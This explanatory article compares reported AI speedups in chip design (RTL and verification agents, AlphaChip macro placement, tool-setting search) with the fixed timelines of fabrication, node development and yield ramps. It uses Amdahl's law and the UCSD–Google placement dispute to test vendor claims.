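# AI speedups in chip design compared with AI speedups in chip manufacturing

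## From chip specification to volume production

Chip design turns a list of requirements into an exact geometric description of an integrated circuit. Chip manufacturing builds that circuit on silicon wafers, in quantity and at a price customers will pay. Most advanced chips are designed by one company, such as Nvidia, AMD or MediaTek, and built by another, called a foundry, which manufactures other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC, of Taiwan. Designers now use AI to arrange circuits, write code and find errors, while foundries use it to compute masks, tune their processes and trace the causes of failure. Companies report the gains in different units, so comparing them requires a common timeline from the first specification to full production.

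The comparison matters because AI developers train and run their models on chips, which are in short supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". If AI helps engineers make better chips, and better chips make for better AI, the speed of that loop depends on every step between the idea for a chip and a data centre full of working ones. Saving a month in design shortens the loop by a month only if it doesn't lead to a longer wait at a later step.

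### Design, up to tape-out

Planners first write a specification, which sets out what the chip is for, when it has to be on sale and how far it should improve on its predecessor in power, performance and area (PPA). Designers trade these three off against one another. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) point out in *The EDA Primer* that firms now also talk to their suppliers this early, to secure wafers, memory and packaging. Architects then divide the chip into blocks such as processor cores, memories and external links, give each block an area budget and simulate how the blocks will perform together.

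Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. In most large chips, the company's own staff write only 20–30% of the RTL from scratch, and the rest consists of blocks that the company reuses or licenses.

Verification means showing that the RTL meets its specification. Engineers simulate the circuit under millions of randomly generated inputs. For critical blocks, they also use formal tools to prove that a property holds for every possible input. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's total labour, though its share of the schedule may differ because many engineers verify in parallel. Most test cases go quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks because engineers must write special tests for rare situations. Once the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bug remains open, it freezes the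 RTL and changes the logic afterwards only through a formal procedure.

From here, engineers rely more on electronic design automation (EDA), the software they use to design and check chips and prepare them for manufacture. Synthesis converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement gives every gate a position on the die, the small rectangle of silicon that will become the chip. Routing draws the metal wires that join the gates, in 10 to 19 layers. The tools repeat these steps many times, because a wire that is too long makes a signal arrive late, and fixing it may push other gates out of place.

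At sign-off, the team checks that every signal arrives on time, that enough power reaches every transistor, that the layout matches the netlist, and that all shapes obey the foundry's design rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. Then it sends the finished layout to the foundry. This handover is called tape-out because the file used to be sent on magnetic tape.

The steps overlap. A timing failure during routing can require engineers to revise the RTL. Months before the first chips arrive, software teams load the RTL into emulators and boot an operating system on the emulated design. Emulators are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that run the design about a thousand times faster than a software simulation does. Because of this overlap, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, rather than the sum of all the steps.

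For design as a whole, Wei gives a figure of two to three years of preparation for an advanced process, which includes learning the technology as well as designing the chip. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had reason to stress how long a customer needs to change foundry. Other reported times are much shorter. *3D Chips* (Kapoor, 2025), a blog post from the large EDA vendor Synopsys, reports that the chip company Socionext reached two tape-outs of a stacked two-die chip within seven months of starting design. OpenAI gives nine months for its Jalapeño accelerator, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Counts like these start with the design work, so they leave out earlier planning. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025) reports that AI chip makers are moving from a new release every 18–24 months to one every 12, but the interval between releases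 is not the design time, because a firm can release a chip every year with two-year designs if its projects overlap.

### From masks to volume

The foundry first turns the layout into masks. A mask is a patterned plate whose image a lithography machine projects onto the wafer to form one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Turnaround times were roughly 7 to 13 days per mask in a survey of mask makers, but Semiconductor Engineering reported that survey when 10nm and 7nm were the newest processes, so it is too old to cover 2nm.

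Machines process a wafer by repeatedly depositing a film, coating it with light-sensitive resist, exposing the resist through a mask, etching away part of the film, and cleaning and measuring the result. A complex wafer can require up to 1,400 process steps, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group. The time a wafer takes to get through a fab (chip factory) is called the fab cycle time, and most of it is spent waiting for machines. In a 2021 statement quoted by EmbeddedRelated, the SIA put the cycle time at 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes.

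*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical cycle time at 2nm. The number comes from a presentation by Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that aims for 50 days and so benefits from a slow benchmark, but 120 days is well within the trade group's range. Wong and colleagues' figures are less consistent, with three to four months for fabrication but only 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, a period that includes fabrication. At 2nm, the shorter figure seems plausible mainly for a hot lot, a batch that the customer pays to have prioritized, which saves several weeks.

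When a wafer is finished, fine probes touch each chip to test whether it works. The share of working chips is the yield. Defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer, allows comparison between products of different sizes, since a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, a one-square-centimetre chip fails about one time in ten. The largest chip that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 8.6 square centimetres, fails more than half the time.

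Manufacturers then put the good dies into packages, which protect them and connect them to external circuits, and test them again. The industry association allowed up to six weeks for packaging and testing. EmbeddedRelated also cites a maker of simple chips that needed three weeks or less, and a chart from the car-chip maker NXP that shows about seven weeks for the steps after the fab.

The first packaged chips go to the designer for bring-up, in which engineers power them on, run the firmware and look for faults that verification missed. This first version is called A0, and Wong and colleagues write that it rarely goes into production. To fix a small fault, the team changes a few masks in the metal layers and calls the result A1. To fix a deeper one, the team repeats verification and layout, usually pays for a full new set of masks, and calls the result B0. Each version is a stepping, and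 each return to the factory with new masks is a respin. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, and a respin adds months. Intel's long-delayed server processor Sapphire Rapids reached stepping E5.

Synopsys estimates that at least 58% of ASICs, chips built for one particular use, needed a respin (a design revision after the first chips are made) in 2024. Synopsys sells software meant to prevent respins, so it benefits from a high estimate. Still, the figure seems plausible, because most design teams routinely schedule time for several revisions.

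In qualification, the next step, engineers run sample chips hot to expose those that would fail early, typically for 72 to 168 hours and for up to 1,000 hours where lives depend on the part. The foundry can then begin the ramp, raising output towards the planned rate while improving the yield. Wei puts the ramp at one to two years from product approval. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* counts from tape-out, which is earlier, and gives about a year to reach a commercial yield on advanced processes and three to six months on mature ones. The time to volume is the whole span from the start of design until output reaches the planned rate.

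The design steps overlap too much for separate durations and share the first row of the table. Some later rows overlap as well.

| Step | Typical duration | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, architecture, RTL, verification, synthesis, placement and routing, sign-off | 2–3 years | 7 months (counted from design kickoff) to 3 years | TSMC; Kapoor |
| Mask making | 9–10 days per mask | 7–13 days (older processes) | Semiconductor Engineering |
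| Tape-out to first silicon | 8–12 weeks | several weeks less with a hot lot | Wong and colleagues |
| Wafer processing, ordinary lots | 3–4 months (about 120 days at 2nm) | 14–20 weeks | Wong and colleagues; van Gerven; EmbeddedRelated |
| Packaging and test | 6 weeks | 3–7 weeks (simpler chips) | EmbeddedRelated |
| Bring-up and validation | months | formerly years | Wong and colleagues |
| Respin, if needed | months | from a few metal masks to a full new set | Wong and colleagues |
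| Stress tests for qualification | 72–168 hours | up to 1,000 hours | Wong and colleagues |
| Ramp to volume | 1–2 years | about 1 year from tape-out to commercial yield; 3–6 months on mature processes | TSMC; Futurum |

Wei's two figures alone add up to between three and five years. Even in steady production, years after the design work has ended, a chip can take up to 26 weeks to go from blank wafer to finished part.

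### The product calendar and the process-node calendar

Everything described so far belongs to the product calendar, the schedule for one new chip. This schedule is simplest when the chip uses a process that already works. Socionext's stacked chip, for example, used TSMC's N3 and N5 processes, which had both been in volume production for years.

The foundry develops process nodes on its own schedule. A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, such as N3 or its successor N2, and takes years to develop before any customer's product ships. When TSMC (2022) announced that N2 would use a new kind of transistor, the nanosheet, Wei said the company had already worked on nanosheets for more than 15 years. TSMC's board approved construction of the N2 fab early that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*.

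The next stage was risk production, a limited run before the process is ready for full output. According to SemiAnalysis, it generally starts a year before high-volume manufacturing. TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) cited a Taiwanese press report that TSMC had finished this stage by January 2025. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, its engineers moved that year from consolidating the basic process to raising its yield, while customers were already taping out. Volume production began in the last quarter and then had to ramp up. In June 2026, TrendForce reported 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and a projected capacity of nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. The next full node, A14, was by then well into development, with volume production planned for 2028.

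A chip on a brand-new node cannot enter volume production until both its design and the manufacturing process are ready. On 14 April 2025 AMD announced that it had taped out and brought up "Venice", a server processor, on N2. On 21 May 2026 AMD (2026) announced the start of its production ramp, 13 months later. Some of that time will have gone into validation and corrections. But N2 did not enter volume production until the last quarter of 2025, so for at least the first five months AMD could not have shipped in quantity even with a perfect design. Phone chips follow the same pattern. MediaTek (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had taped out its flagship on N2P, an improved N2, and expected volume production in late 2026. TSMC had scheduled N2P itself for the second half of that year.

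### The process design kit

AMD and MediaTek could design for an unfinished process because the foundry had given them a process design kit (PDK), a package of design rules, transistor models and data files that EDA tools read. It describes how the transistors and wires will behave and which shapes the factory can print, but leaves out the factory's recipe for making them.

The foundry releases new versions of the design kit as it develops the process. Versions 0.1 and 0.3 are based on computer simulations of the transistors and have wide margins of error. Only the foundry's closest partners receive them, for early architecture studies. Version 0.5 adds measurements from the first test wafers. Ordinary customers get access at this point, and real design usually begins, starting with test chips. For version 0.9, the foundry has measured its transistors across the full range of manufacturing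 variation, voltage and temperature. Customers use version 1.0 for production tape-outs. Between releases, the foundry tightens the design rules as it learns from real wafers, so a designer who started early may have to rework a layout that followed the rules a few months before.

Wong and colleagues say in one place that the first kits reach partners up to two years before volume production, and in another that the closest partners get access at least three years ahead. The dates they list for Intel's 18A process fit the longer figure. Early customers had version 0.3 in September 2022, lead customers had an engineering release of version 0.5 by March 2023, and version 1.0 followed in July 2024. Intel launched its first 18A processors, the Panther Lake family, in January 2026, 40 months after version 0.3 and 18 months after version 1.0. TrendForce (2025) reported that Rapidus has planned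 a shorter schedule, with a 2nm kit for customers in the first quarter of 2026 and mass production in 2027.

The kit thus lets design work and process development run in parallel for years. It also limits how much a faster design team can gain on a new node, because a layout finished before version 1.0 still has to wait for the final rules before production tape-out.

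## What a reported speedup measures

In March 2026, Synopsys (2026) said that AI agents for writing and verifying RTL were helping customers double their productivity, and that a few had increased it fivefold. In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a verification agent that was up to 50 times faster. The March figures are for productivity in a process that takes a team four to six months on a large chip. The July figure is for the time until the RTL has passed verification, and it probably comes from a smaller job, since Synopsys describes weeks of labour turning into hours. None of these figures measures how many months sooner a chip would reach the market.

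### Six measures

Computer run time is how long a machine takes to finish a calculation. Synopsys reports that its circuit simulator runs about 18 times faster with graphics processors than on ordinary processors alone. An engineer who starts a ten-hour simulation at six in the evening and reads the result at nine the next morning would still read it at nine if the run took only one hour.

Engineer hours are the total hours that everyone spends on a job. Productivity is output per engineer hour, so doubling it halves the hours a job takes. Suppose four engineers need ten weeks to write a set of tests, and with AI two engineers can do it in the same time. The company saves 20 engineer-weeks but doesn't finish any sooner.

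A task's elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish, including waiting. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has described a case where both labour and elapsed time fell. For each new manufacturing process, Nvidia has to adapt its library of 2,500–3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build larger ones. This used to take eight people about ten months, or "80 person months" in Dally's words, quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*. NVCell, a program that learns by trial and error, now does the job overnight on one graphics processor. The comparison doesn't include the labour of building NVCell.

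Those ten months would shorten a new chip's schedule only if everyone else had been waiting for the library. That seems unlikely, because engineers can write and verify most RTL before they have the cells. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Dally calls verification the "long pole", the step that most prolongs the schedule.

The elapsed time of a whole project depends on where the count starts and stops. OpenAI (2026) gives nine months for Jalapeño "from design to production", while *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out.

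AI can also raise the quality that a team reaches in a given time, which engineers usually measure by power, performance and area (PPA). Dally says that some circuits designed by Nvidia's AI are 20–30% better than human designs. Suppose a team spends eight weeks on layout with or without AI, and the AI version uses 10% less power. Customers get a better chip on the same date. To save time instead, the team would have to stop as soon as its layout was as good as the one made without AI.

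Factories report gains in output or yield. If a fab raises its yield from 60% to 75%, it gets 25% more working chips from the same wafers, but each wafer still takes 120 days. The fab could cut waiting so that each wafer takes 100 days without producing more per month, because its slowest group of machines would still handle the same number of wafers. A higher yield can still shorten the time to volume, because the fab needs fewer wafers to reach the planned number of working chips.

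Companies also switch between multiples and percentages. A day after the 50-fold announcement, Synopsys (2026) reported that an AI debugging workflow had cut debug cycle time by 25–40% in early evaluations, which makes debugging 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

### From a task to a project

To convert a faster task into a shorter project, suppose that the critical path takes a time T and that one step takes a share p of it. The step then lasts pT, and everything else lasts (1 − p)T. If engineers make the step s times faster, it lasts pT/s while the rest stays the same. Dividing the new total by T gives:

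new duration ÷ old duration = (1 − p) + p/s

The saving, as a share of the old duration, is p(1 − 1/s), which can never exceed p, even if the step takes no time. Doubling the step's speed achieves half of that maximum and a tenfold speedup achieves 90%, so very high multiples add little. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same argument about the limits of speeding up computers.

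The following table gives illustrative figures for a project in which design and post-tape-out work take 18 months each, one after the other, and each faster step lies on the critical path.

| Illustrative change | Share of the 36 months (p) | Speedup (s) | Time saved | Cut in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All design work becomes twice as fast | 50% | 2 | 9 months | 25% |
| (a) Design becomes instant | 50% | unlimited | 18 months | 50% |
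| (b) A six-week design task becomes ten times faster | 3.8% | 10 | 5.4 weeks | 3.5% |
| (c) A two-week computation becomes sixty times faster | 1.3% | 60 | just under 2 weeks | 1.3% |

The tenfold speedup saves almost three times as much time as the sixtyfold one because it applies to a longer task. But if engineers have to run the two-week computation five times in a row, the sixtyfold speedup saves more, almost ten weeks in total.

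Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) provides an estimate of p for verification, which took about half of project time among its 604 participants. Siemens sells verification software, and nearly half of the participants worked on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that need no new masks for each design, so the share is only a rough guide for a large custom chip. If verification makes up half the critical path of an 18-month design, making it twice as fast shortens the design to 13.5 months, and making it 50 times as fast shortens the design to about 9.2 months.

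The figure of up to 70% that Wong and colleagues give for verification is a share of labour, so it would be a mistake to use it for p. Setting p at 70% would make the 50-fold speedup seem to cut design time to less than six months.

The formula also assumes that speeding up one step leaves the others unchanged, which often isn't true. If AI writes RTL faster but with more errors, verification takes longer. But better verification can save time long after tape-out. Suppose a new verification tool takes as long as the old one but raises the chance of avoiding a six-month respin from 40% to 60%. It saves 1.2 months on average, although no step has become faster.

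### Slack

A step has slack if it can finish late without delaying the project. Suppose a team needs 20 weeks to verify a processor core and 14 weeks to verify a memory controller. It does both at once and must finish both before freezing the RTL. The memory controller verification has six weeks of slack. If AI cuts that verification to one week, the team still can't freeze the RTL until week 20.

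Speeding up the processor core's verification helps, but by less than the formula suggests. If AI halves it from 20 weeks to ten, the team saves only six weeks, because the memory controller's verification still takes 14. Cutting that to ten weeks as well would save another four. The same cut would have saved nothing while the core still took 20 weeks, so a speedup that saves no time at first can become valuable once other steps are shorter.

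A whole design can have slack too, if the chip is ready before its process enters volume production.

### Checking a claim

A reported speedup depends on its baseline. Synopsys's footnote to its 50-fold figure gives the baseline as "traditional verification workflows" without the company's agents, but doesn't give the size of the circuit, the number of engineers or the tools they used. The figure also depends on what is measured and what is held constant. For cuLitho, software that computes masks on graphics processors, Nvidia (2024) reported a speedup of 40–60 times, whereas Nvidia (2026) reported a 20–50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time at TSMC, at the same cost of ownership.

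Most of these figures also come from companies that sell the tools. Synopsys (2026) reported that its AI tools had roughly doubled productivity at AMD, halved time to sign-off and cut design costs by a factor of five. The list of results names no chip or baseline. An AMD executive quoted in the announcement agrees that the tools save time but gives no numbers. The World Economic Forum, which honoured the two companies for this work, wrote that AMD had doubled its design speed, but the announcement describes no independent measurement. Doubled productivity would halve labour costs, which would not fully explain a fivefold fall in total cost.

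OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved the compute blocks of Jalapeño, and that the same approach had brought gains on AMD hardware. A gain on one block is smaller when measured over the whole chip. If AI makes a block 10% smaller and the block covers a fifth of the chip, the chip shrinks by only 2%. Similarly, a team that finishes one block early still has to wait for the others before it can tape out.

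The best confirmation of a speedup is a finished product, because a fast design may contain errors that engineers find only in silicon. Siemens reports that in the 2026 survey, only 5% of participants working on chips other than FPGAs said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure implies that about 86% needed a respin, well above Synopsys' minimum of 58% for that year. Siemens warns that the survey doesn't identify a cause for the decline, so it isn't evidence that AI tools make chips worse. But such a low success rate makes tape-out a weak end point for a claim about speed, since a team that tapes out two months early and then needs an extra respin has probably lost time overall. Futurum makes a similar point about Jalapeño, which taped out in nine months but still had validation and the yield ramp ahead.

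Finally, the team may have used the time it saved to improve the chip. If AI cuts one layout attempt from four days to two, engineers with eight weeks for layout can try twice as many versions in that time. Something like this may have happened at AMD, where Synopsys says design exploration grew by 25%. This is often a sensible choice, since a chip that uses less power can be worth more to customers than one that arrives a few weeks earlier. The company should then report the gain as better PPA, because also reporting it as time saved would count the same hours twice.

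### Latency and cadence

Latency is how long one chip takes from the start of design to volume production, and cadence is how often a company releases a new chip. Companies easily confuse the two. Synopsys' figures for AI chip makers, a drop from 18–24 months to 12, refer to the interval between releases, but AMD gave the same figures in 2024 for "design cycles".

Suppose a company takes three years to develop each chip and starts a new project every year. It releases a chip every year and always has three projects under way. If AI halves the engineer hours per chip, the same staff can run six projects at once and release a chip every six months, as long as the company can also pay for the extra masks and get enough wafers. Each chip still takes three years. If AI instead cuts development time to two years and the company keeps starting one project a year, it still releases one chip a year,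 but each chip reflects decisions that are a year more recent.

Latency therefore limits how quickly a company can use what it has learned. With a three-year latency and yearly releases, by the time engineers see how a chip performs in volume production, they have already started the next two designs and are about to start the third. If the company released chips twice as often, five later designs would already be under way. Some late changes are possible, but most of what the engineers learn has to wait for a new design, which will take another three years to reach volume production.

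## Placement and design-space exploration

Macro placement is probably the best-known design task that researchers have tried to speed up with AI. A macro is a ready-made component, usually a block of memory, that is much larger than a standard cell. Engineers fix the positions of the macros first, and the EDA tools then fit up to several million standard cells around them. If a macro is badly placed, the wires to it become long, signals arrive late, and other wires are crowded into the remaining gaps.

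There are far too many arrangements to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Google's method, puts the number of ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 cells at more than 10²⁵⁰⁰, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for the board game Go. Evaluating a single placement can also take the EDA tools up to 72 hours. If the result misses its targets, the engineers move the macros and try again, or ask their colleagues to change the RTL. According to the paper, this goes on for months.

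### How AlphaChip works

Google's method, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024, treats placement as a single-player game. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

The program represents the netlist as a graph whose nodes are macros or clusters of standard cells and whose edges are the connections between them. A neural network describes each node with a list of numbers, based at first on the node's type, size, position and connections. It then updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring nodes, so that the numbers also reflect the node's surroundings. Google's researchers first trained this network to predict the reward for 10,000 placements.

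A second network uses these numbers to choose a position for one macro at a time. It assigns a probability to each cell of a grid, leaving out cells where the macro would break a hard limit. Once all macros are in place, a simpler algorithm positions the clusters of standard cells, pulling connected components together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Only then does the program get its reward:

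reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of pins that a wire must join and adding its width and height. Congestion measures how much wiring must pass through the most crowded parts of the block, and density measures how tightly components fill the fullest parts. The weights λ and γ are both 0.01 in the paper, but 0.5 and 1 in the code Google later released. Engineers call the sum in brackets the proxy cost because it stands in for power, performance and area, which take much longer to measure.

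Google's researchers pre-trained the program on up to 20 blocks for 48 hours so that it could apply what it had learned to a new block. They then trained it further on the new block for up to six hours. The headline claim of "under six hours" covers only the further training, not the pre-training, whose results the company can reuse, or the later evaluation by EDA tools.

The 2021 paper describes AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It compares them with manual layouts on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. On one block, AlphaChip's layout was 16% smaller and used 12% less power than the engineers' version. But its total negative slack, the total time by which signals arrive late, was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout. On another block, the engineers' layout was slightly better on power and clearly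 better on total negative slack. "Comparable" is therefore fair for some of the results, but AlphaChip did worse on a few.

Google kept using the method. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that it supplied 10 block layouts for the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 for the v5p (September 2021) and 25 for Trillium (October 2022). It also supplied seven for Axion, a general-purpose server processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that MediaTek, which makes phone chips, extended the method for its own use, and that AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts that take people weeks or months. The TPU team was slow to trust the layouts, even after they beat human experts' layouts on the usual metrics.

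### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), tested Google's released code on three open-source circuits, each in a 45nm and a 12nm process. They compared it with human experts, a commercial placer from the EDA vendor Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a starting arrangement, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the placement and some that worsen it, which helps it get past arrangements that no single change would improve. It accepts fewer harmful changes as the run goes on.

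Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and in all 17 cases from an older academic benchmark. On the two larger circuits, human experts also did better on the final measurements after routing. But Google's method had less total negative slack than annealing in four of the six cases.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They mainly objected that the group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, one of the three circuits, a program without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. They also said the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen old manufacturing processes.

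The group then repeated the work with these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, reports the results. The group used a checkpoint that Google had since released, a copy of the program pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | up to 20 blocks, 48 hours | none | Google's checkpoint; also the group's own |
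| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting trial placements | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training rounds | not comparable | 200 | up to 400 |
| Manufacturing process | 7nm or newer | 45nm and 12nm | 45nm, 12nm and 7nm |

The group also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. In the new tests, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, and Google's method did in the other three. Human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six cases with large circuits. The table of results for the 45nm version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, shows how much the ranking depends on the measure.

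| Method | Routed wire | Power | Total negative slack | Time to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns | under 12 hours |

Cadence's tool needed 30% less wire than AlphaChip, but the finished block used only 3% less power. Annealing also needed less wire than AlphaChip but had twice the total negative slack. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their hardware trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than the setup Google recommends. At Google's speed, the 64-hour run would take about 25 hours, still more than twice as long as annealing.

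The new evidence on pre-training is mixed. For Ariane, the program without pre-training reached a good solution about as quickly as the pre-trained ones, which contradicts Google's figures. But when the group built a circuit four times as large, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and training from Google's checkpoint succeeded. So Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training can matter a great deal. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did worse than annealing, which produced a layout with 12% less wire in 10 hours, compared with AlphaChip's 189.

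The two sides also disagree about how well the proxy cost predicts the final measurements. The San Diego group ranked 30 AlphaChip placements of one circuit by proxy cost and again by each final measurement. The agreement between rankings was 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar result in 2023 by pointing out that the group looked only at placements with a low proxy cost. The objection is reasonable, since it is harder to rank good placements than to tell good ones from bad. But a team laying out a real chip has to choose among good placements, so the weak agreement matters in practice.

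Another objection was that Cadence's placer, closed software released years after AlphaChip, might have copied it. The group therefore tested the 2019 version, which predates Google's first publication. On the 7nm version of Ariane, the 2019 placer needed 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip, but its total negative slack was somewhat worse.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip, while Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, the academic placer that the 2021 paper claimed to beat. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, calculated from the San Diego group's results that Google's method needs 35% more wire than RePlAce, so his figure doesn't independently confirm those results. The magazine asked Google for benchmark results and got none.

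Nobody outside Google can check how well AlphaChip works on TPUs. Google trains it on blocks from earlier TPU generations and applies it to similar blocks in the next one, whereas the public tests applied a program trained on TPU blocks to unrelated processors. AlphaChip could therefore be the better choice for TPUs even if it does poorly on other chips. Goldie and colleagues report a blind comparison from May 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. They say licence terms prevent them from publishing a comparison with named tools. Google's continued use of the method on such expensive chips is some evidence in its favour, but as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders.

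More recent research has focused on the reward used in training. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), by Chen, Xue and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei, argues that learning-based placers often fall short of experts because researchers train them mainly to shorten wires. The team instead trains a model to infer from finished expert layouts what makes a placement good, and reports that the model can learn from a single design. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a set of placement tests, similarly warns that wirelength may not reflect the final power, performance and area.

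Some researchers now carry their tests through to routing. *Re2MaP* (2025) compares a new placer with seven others, not including AlphaChip, on seven routed designs. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses AI models that process images and text, routes four designs but keeps wirelength as the main score, partly because many academic test circuits lack the files needed to calculate timing and power. These tests are therefore better for comparing new academic methods with one another than for settling the argument about AlphaChip.

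### Searching the tool settings

AlphaChip replaces one step of layout. Commercial products such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus keep the existing EDA tools and search for the best way to run them. Engineers call this design-space exploration.

EDA tools have many settings that control, for example, the level of effort spent on saving power or how densely the software packs the cells. A Cadence (2023) presentation lists tool options, design constraints and the choice of cell library as things to vary. Twenty settings with four values each give about a trillion combinations, and Synopsys' *Deliver Better, Faster, Cheaper Semiconductors with DSO.ai* advertises a search through "trillions of design recipes".

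Each run starts with one combination of settings. The EDA tools carry out synthesis, placement and routing, or just one of these stages, and measure the result. The search software then scores the result against the team's PPA targets. A team that cares most about battery life can give power more weight. A layout that breaks the foundry's rules is useless, however good its other measurements are. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to pick more promising settings for the next batch of runs.

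Engineers do the same thing by hand. They launch a few runs, wait, compare the results and decide what to change, but they can read only a limited number of reports. Chuang and Gil, in *Boost Chip Design with AI*, say that a team working by hand keeps three to five machines busy for months, whereas DSO.ai uses 15 to 30 machines for weeks. Total computing may be about the same, since four machines running for 20 weeks do as much work as 20 machines running for four. The time saved comes from running more trials in parallel and not waiting for an engineer between batches. Chuang works for Synopsys and Gil for Amazon's cloud business, which rents out the machines, so both companies gain if customers adopt this approach.

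Parallel runs can't remove all the waiting. If one run takes two days and the software needs ten successive batches to find settings that work, the search takes 20 days however many machines the team rents. Experience from an earlier project can reduce the number of batches, and Synopsys advertises this kind of reuse.

The published customer results all come from the vendors or from their customers' statements in vendor announcements:

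- STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, said in an announcement by Synopsys (2023) that DSO.ai had more than tripled its productivity in exploring PPA for a new Arm processor core. The baseline is presumably the company's earlier manual method, but the announcement gives no hours or dates.
- Samsung used DSO.ai on a chip that ran more than 100 MHz above its target frequency, according to a Synopsys announcement carried by The Fast Mode. It also saved "weeks of manual design effort". The baseline for the frequency is the target, so the figure doesn't reveal what Samsung's engineers would have reached without the tool.
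- MediaTek reduced the die area by 5% and power by more than 6% on one block with Cerebrus, as Cadence announced in 2022. The announcement doesn't describe the layout that served as the baseline or say how long either version took.

Cadence's general claims are larger. At the launch of Cerebrus, Cadence (2021) promised up to ten times the productivity of a manual approach and up to 20% better PPA. For a newer version built around AI agents, the company claims that a whole chip reaches the market five times faster, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Introducing Cadence Cerebrus AI Studio* (2025). This can't be true of the full path to volume production, because even instant design would only halve the illustrative 36-month project. Early users of the newer version, including Samsung's Indian research centre and STMicroelectronics, reported four times the productivity and 8–11% better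 PPA, according to Electronics For You.

### Weeks saved or a better chip

There is no good public figure for how much of a project's critical path placement and tool tuning take up. Mirhoseini and colleagues say that placement takes months, and Synopsys says that manual exploration typically does too. These periods probably overlap, because engineers adjust the macros and the tool settings in the same rounds of layout. The San Diego group's human experts placed the macros of each test circuit in under 12 hours, so most of the months that Mirhoseini and colleagues describe must go into evaluating and revising layouts, at least for circuits of that size.

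This limits how much time a faster placer can save. Suppose an engineer needs five days to prepare a placement, the EDA tools need three days to evaluate it, and the block needs ten rounds, for a total of 80 days. If AI prepares each placement in a quarter of a day, that step becomes 20 times as fast, but the ten rounds still take 32.5 days. To save much more, the team would need fewer rounds or faster evaluation. Even then, the chip tapes out earlier only if this block was among the slowest.

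Speeding up tool tuning offers a similar saving. If tuning takes four months on the critical path and AI cuts it to six weeks, the team tapes out about two and a half months earlier, or 7% of a 36-month project.

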